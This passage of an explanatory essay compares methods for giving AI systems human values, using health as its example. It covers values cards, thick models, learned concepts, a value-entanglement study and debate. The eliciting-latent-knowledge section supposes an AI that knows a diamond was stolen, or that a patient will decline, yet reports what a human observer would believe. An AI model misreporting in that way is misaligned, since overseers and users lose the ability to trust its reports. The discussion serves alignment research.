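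Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values apply beyond the message that prompted them. Participants chose from a mixture of cards those that would be wise to use for their own message. They selected 38.2 percent of the cards that other people had written about the same message and 38.3 percent of those written about the other two messages. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any request for advice. The software had also favoured cards similar to the participant's own, which would make any difference harder to detect. None of the messages was as unfamiliar as a question about a grief drug, and the researchers expect the graph to do poorly in situations where no human has become wise. They had not yet trained a model on the graph.

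The same three researchers are among the leaders of a wider programme. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue for "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take without specifying what people should value. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but not what they can say. A bare list of preferences can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad, and a written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't explain what to do when helping a student would mean doing her exam for her. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

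- Limit what counts as a value, for example to criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth.
- Require a link to real life, such as a difficult situation in which someone came to hold the value.
- Check that the value stays useful across many people and situations, as honesty does.
- Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission or explaining how to balance two values that conflict.

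In one example from Edelman and colleagues, a user says he wants to live healthily. The AI asks which aspects he cares about and finds that he wants vitality and joy in physical activity, not the best possible test results. An AI like this would be much less likely to choose the sedative. But the example assumes that the user recognised his own value in the AI's suggestion. Edelman and colleagues warn that when systems store values as plain text, it can be hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they simply accepted. Recording the answer in a better format doesn't remove that problem. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and list one open question as how to tell whether an AI is giving someone moral help or subtly manipulating them.

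### A concept the AI already has

Children learn what "healthy" means without a definition, and an AI trained on enough human language may do so too. Engineers could then try to use a concept the AI has already learned as its goal, instead of building a new one from people's answers. In one version, they let an AI learn from text and video until it has a concept of human flourishing. They find the internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then edit the part of the AI that evaluates its ideas so that it gives a very high score to anything involving flourishing. The AI then favours plans that fit the concept well.

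The effect would be like an idol's influence on an impressionable teenager. If the idol loves the moon, the teenager may come to love it too, and would be appalled by a plot to blow it up. Taping a white paper circle to his ceiling and calling it the moon would not make him feel better, because he cares about the real one. For the same reason, an AI that valued flourishing would have no reason to trick itself into seeing flourishing everywhere. But this works only if the concept is accurate. Someone who believed that the moon was a white circle would be content with the paper. The engineers might also pick out the wrong activity in the AI, such as the activity for its concept of a person in a video saying "human flourishing". And the plan gives them no control over what the AI does in new situations where the features that make up the concept no longer occur together.

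In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth thinks a suitable concept will probably be there to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree". Many neural networks, by contrast, represent trees simply, for example by the activity of one neuron or a small group. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. He gives a probability of about 70 percent that systems trained to predict the world will also represent human values simply.

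If so, people's answers would only have to identify the right concept, which takes much less information than building it. An AI that already had a good concept of what people value could use it to predict their answers, so training might lead the AI to adopt that concept as its goal. But the AI could also predict answers by modelling how people answer, mistakes included. Wentworth hopes for answers that are good enough to single out the concept but too noisy for the AI to learn the pattern of mistakes. He says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. If a simple representation of human values does exist, he gives this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. He gives the whole path about a 10 percent chance in the short term and about 5 percent in the long term. Even if training did produce the right goal, engineers would have no sure way to tell.

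The same ambiguity arises when people ask an AI for facts. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including things that people can't check. Suppose an AI guards the diamond, and a thief replaces it with a photograph that fools the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if engineers trained it only on questions they could answer themselves, it may have learned to say what a person watching the camera would believe. An AI that cares for Miriam's father could predict that he will spend his days in a chair and still report that he will be healthy, because a nurse who saw his test results would think so.

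Recent evidence suggests that models' concepts can match people's closely and still be contaminated. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models keep different kinds of "good" apart. They took 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each, with increasingly bad grammar. People and models rated how moral each action was and how grammatical each sentence was. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Several models gave immoral sentences lower marks for grammar:

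| Model | Model's moral ratings and people's moral ratings | Model's grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Model's grammar ratings and people's moral ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Qwen2.5 7B scored two grammatically correct sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

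The models' internal activity showed the same confusion. To find a "moral direction" in a model, the researchers subtracted its average activity on harmful actions from its average activity on virtuous ones. They found a grammatical direction in a similar way. Sentences' positions along the moral direction agreed with people's judgements of 464 other scenarios, so the direction did capture morality. But in Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the two directions correlated at up to 0.75. An engineer who used the grammatical direction to reward good grammar would have rewarded virtue as well. Suppressing the moral direction repaired the confusion, which suggests that engineers may be able to separate a concept from another once they know which one is mixed into it.

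The confusion between morality and grammar appeared mostly in open-weight models, and many of the models in the study are now old. A similar confusion between morality and price affected some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, which came out in March 2026. Larger models were no less prone to it. The study didn't test health, but an AI's concept of health could mix in youth or cheerfulness in the same way. Because healthy people are often cheerful, this would show up only in cases that separate health from cheerfulness, such as a contented man on a sedative.

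People's values may also be too muddled for any concept to capture. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* raises this possibility and suggests pointing the AI at the process of moral philosophy instead, or at whatever else people use to work out their values. The AI would help people complete that process and then act on the result. For health, the AI would have to help people decide whether they agree with Boorse, Nordenfelt or neither, without steering them.

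### Help before the answer

Irving and Askell doubt that people can always judge cases correctly without help. People answer quickly and with biases. They may lack the expertise to judge, for instance, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, and nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head. A question can also be worded in a way that fails to draw out the right answer when that answer depends on a community's customs. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, people who have played before may know how much the second player should return, but a researcher won't learn this by asking how much most players do return.

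They suggest that people may answer more accurately after hearing the reasons. The AI would ask which option the person prefers in light of a particular argument, instead of just asking "Do you prefer A or B?" In their main proposal, debate, two AIs argue for different answers, a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In their example, the AIs debate where to go on holiday, with the first choosing Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has nothing to add. If the first AI is a skilled debater, it will have chosen its strongest objection, so its defeat is evidence that other objections to Bali would have failed too.

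A debate about the sedative might begin with one AI pointing out that Miriam's father would have normal blood pressure and no pain. Its opponent could win by mentioning that he would stop phoning his daughter. Trying to win the debate gives an AI a reason to bring this up, which it would not have if it were maximising the index. Debate may therefore expose omissions nobody thought to ask about, if at least one of the AIs knows of them.

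Debate rests on the hypothesis that the most convincing arguments lead to true and useful answers. Irving and Askell offer no experimental evidence for this. They call for social scientists to test it, with people playing the part of the AIs so that weak technology doesn't hold the research back. A good judge who can follow an argument they would not have thought of may reach better answers than they could alone. But Irving and Askell warn that a judge who likes having their prejudices confirmed will reward the AI that confirms them, and training will make both AIs better at doing so. They suspect that debate improves people's judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below, though they call this only an intuition.

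Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, which suggests that many people may fall below such a threshold. But the persuaders in that study had no opponent to expose their mistakes, so the result doesn't show that a debate would fail.

Debate also can't settle what a word should mean. Two AIs could agree on every effect of the grief drug, and Miriam's father would still have to decide whether a man who can't grieve is healthy. For Irving and Askell, the correct answer is the one he would give if he had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and no biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are not sure that it is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements aren't simply those of a perfectly rational mind with errors added. They expect some disagreement and uncertainty to remain even then, and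 would have the AI choose something acceptable under any of the remaining views or wait for people to think further.

### Which difficulty each method meets

Each method deals with some of the three difficulties with health better than others.

| Method | Health is hidden | No list of signs is complete | People can't define it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking about cases | Not solved, because people judge only what the description tells them | Partly solved, because descriptions can include details that nobody listed | Solved for familiar cases, but not for new ones |
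| Asking what people attend to | Not solved, because people attend to signs they can notice | Partly solved, because people's memories add signs, but the result is still a list | Partly solved, because specific criteria replace a vague word |
| Using a concept the AI has learned | Solved if the AI infers health as people do and engineers find the right concept | Solved on the same conditions | Solved for familiar cases, but the concept may come apart in new ones |
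| Helping people judge | Partly solved, if the AIs know what people can't see and the truth wins | Partly solved, because an opponent gains by mentioning what is missing | Partly solved, because arguments clarify the choice but don't make it |

Using a learned concept is the only method that could deal fully with the first two difficulties, because the AI would infer health from whatever evidence it had, as a doctor does. It is also the furthest from being usable, since nobody has shown that engineers can find such a concept and make it an AI's goal. The other three methods also depend, though less obviously, on the AI being able to represent human concepts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case in which human concepts can't be translated into an AI's own terms at all. Such an AI couldn't follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words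 mean, and it would misunderstand Miriam's father's answers however carefully it asked.

The methods could also make up for one another's weaknesses, although none of these studies combines them. Miriam's father would tell the AI what he remembers about the painkiller, so it would know to mention alertness in the cases it describes. His judgements of those cases could then show whether the concept engineers had found inside the AI was health, or health mixed with contentment. Debate would be most useful for unfamiliar options, where he is most likely to overlook something.

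The AI could not predict from any of this whether he would call the grief drug healthy, because he may not have an opinion until he has thought about it. The AI can make sure he knows what the drug does and has heard the case for and against it, and should then treat his answer as a decision he is still free to change.
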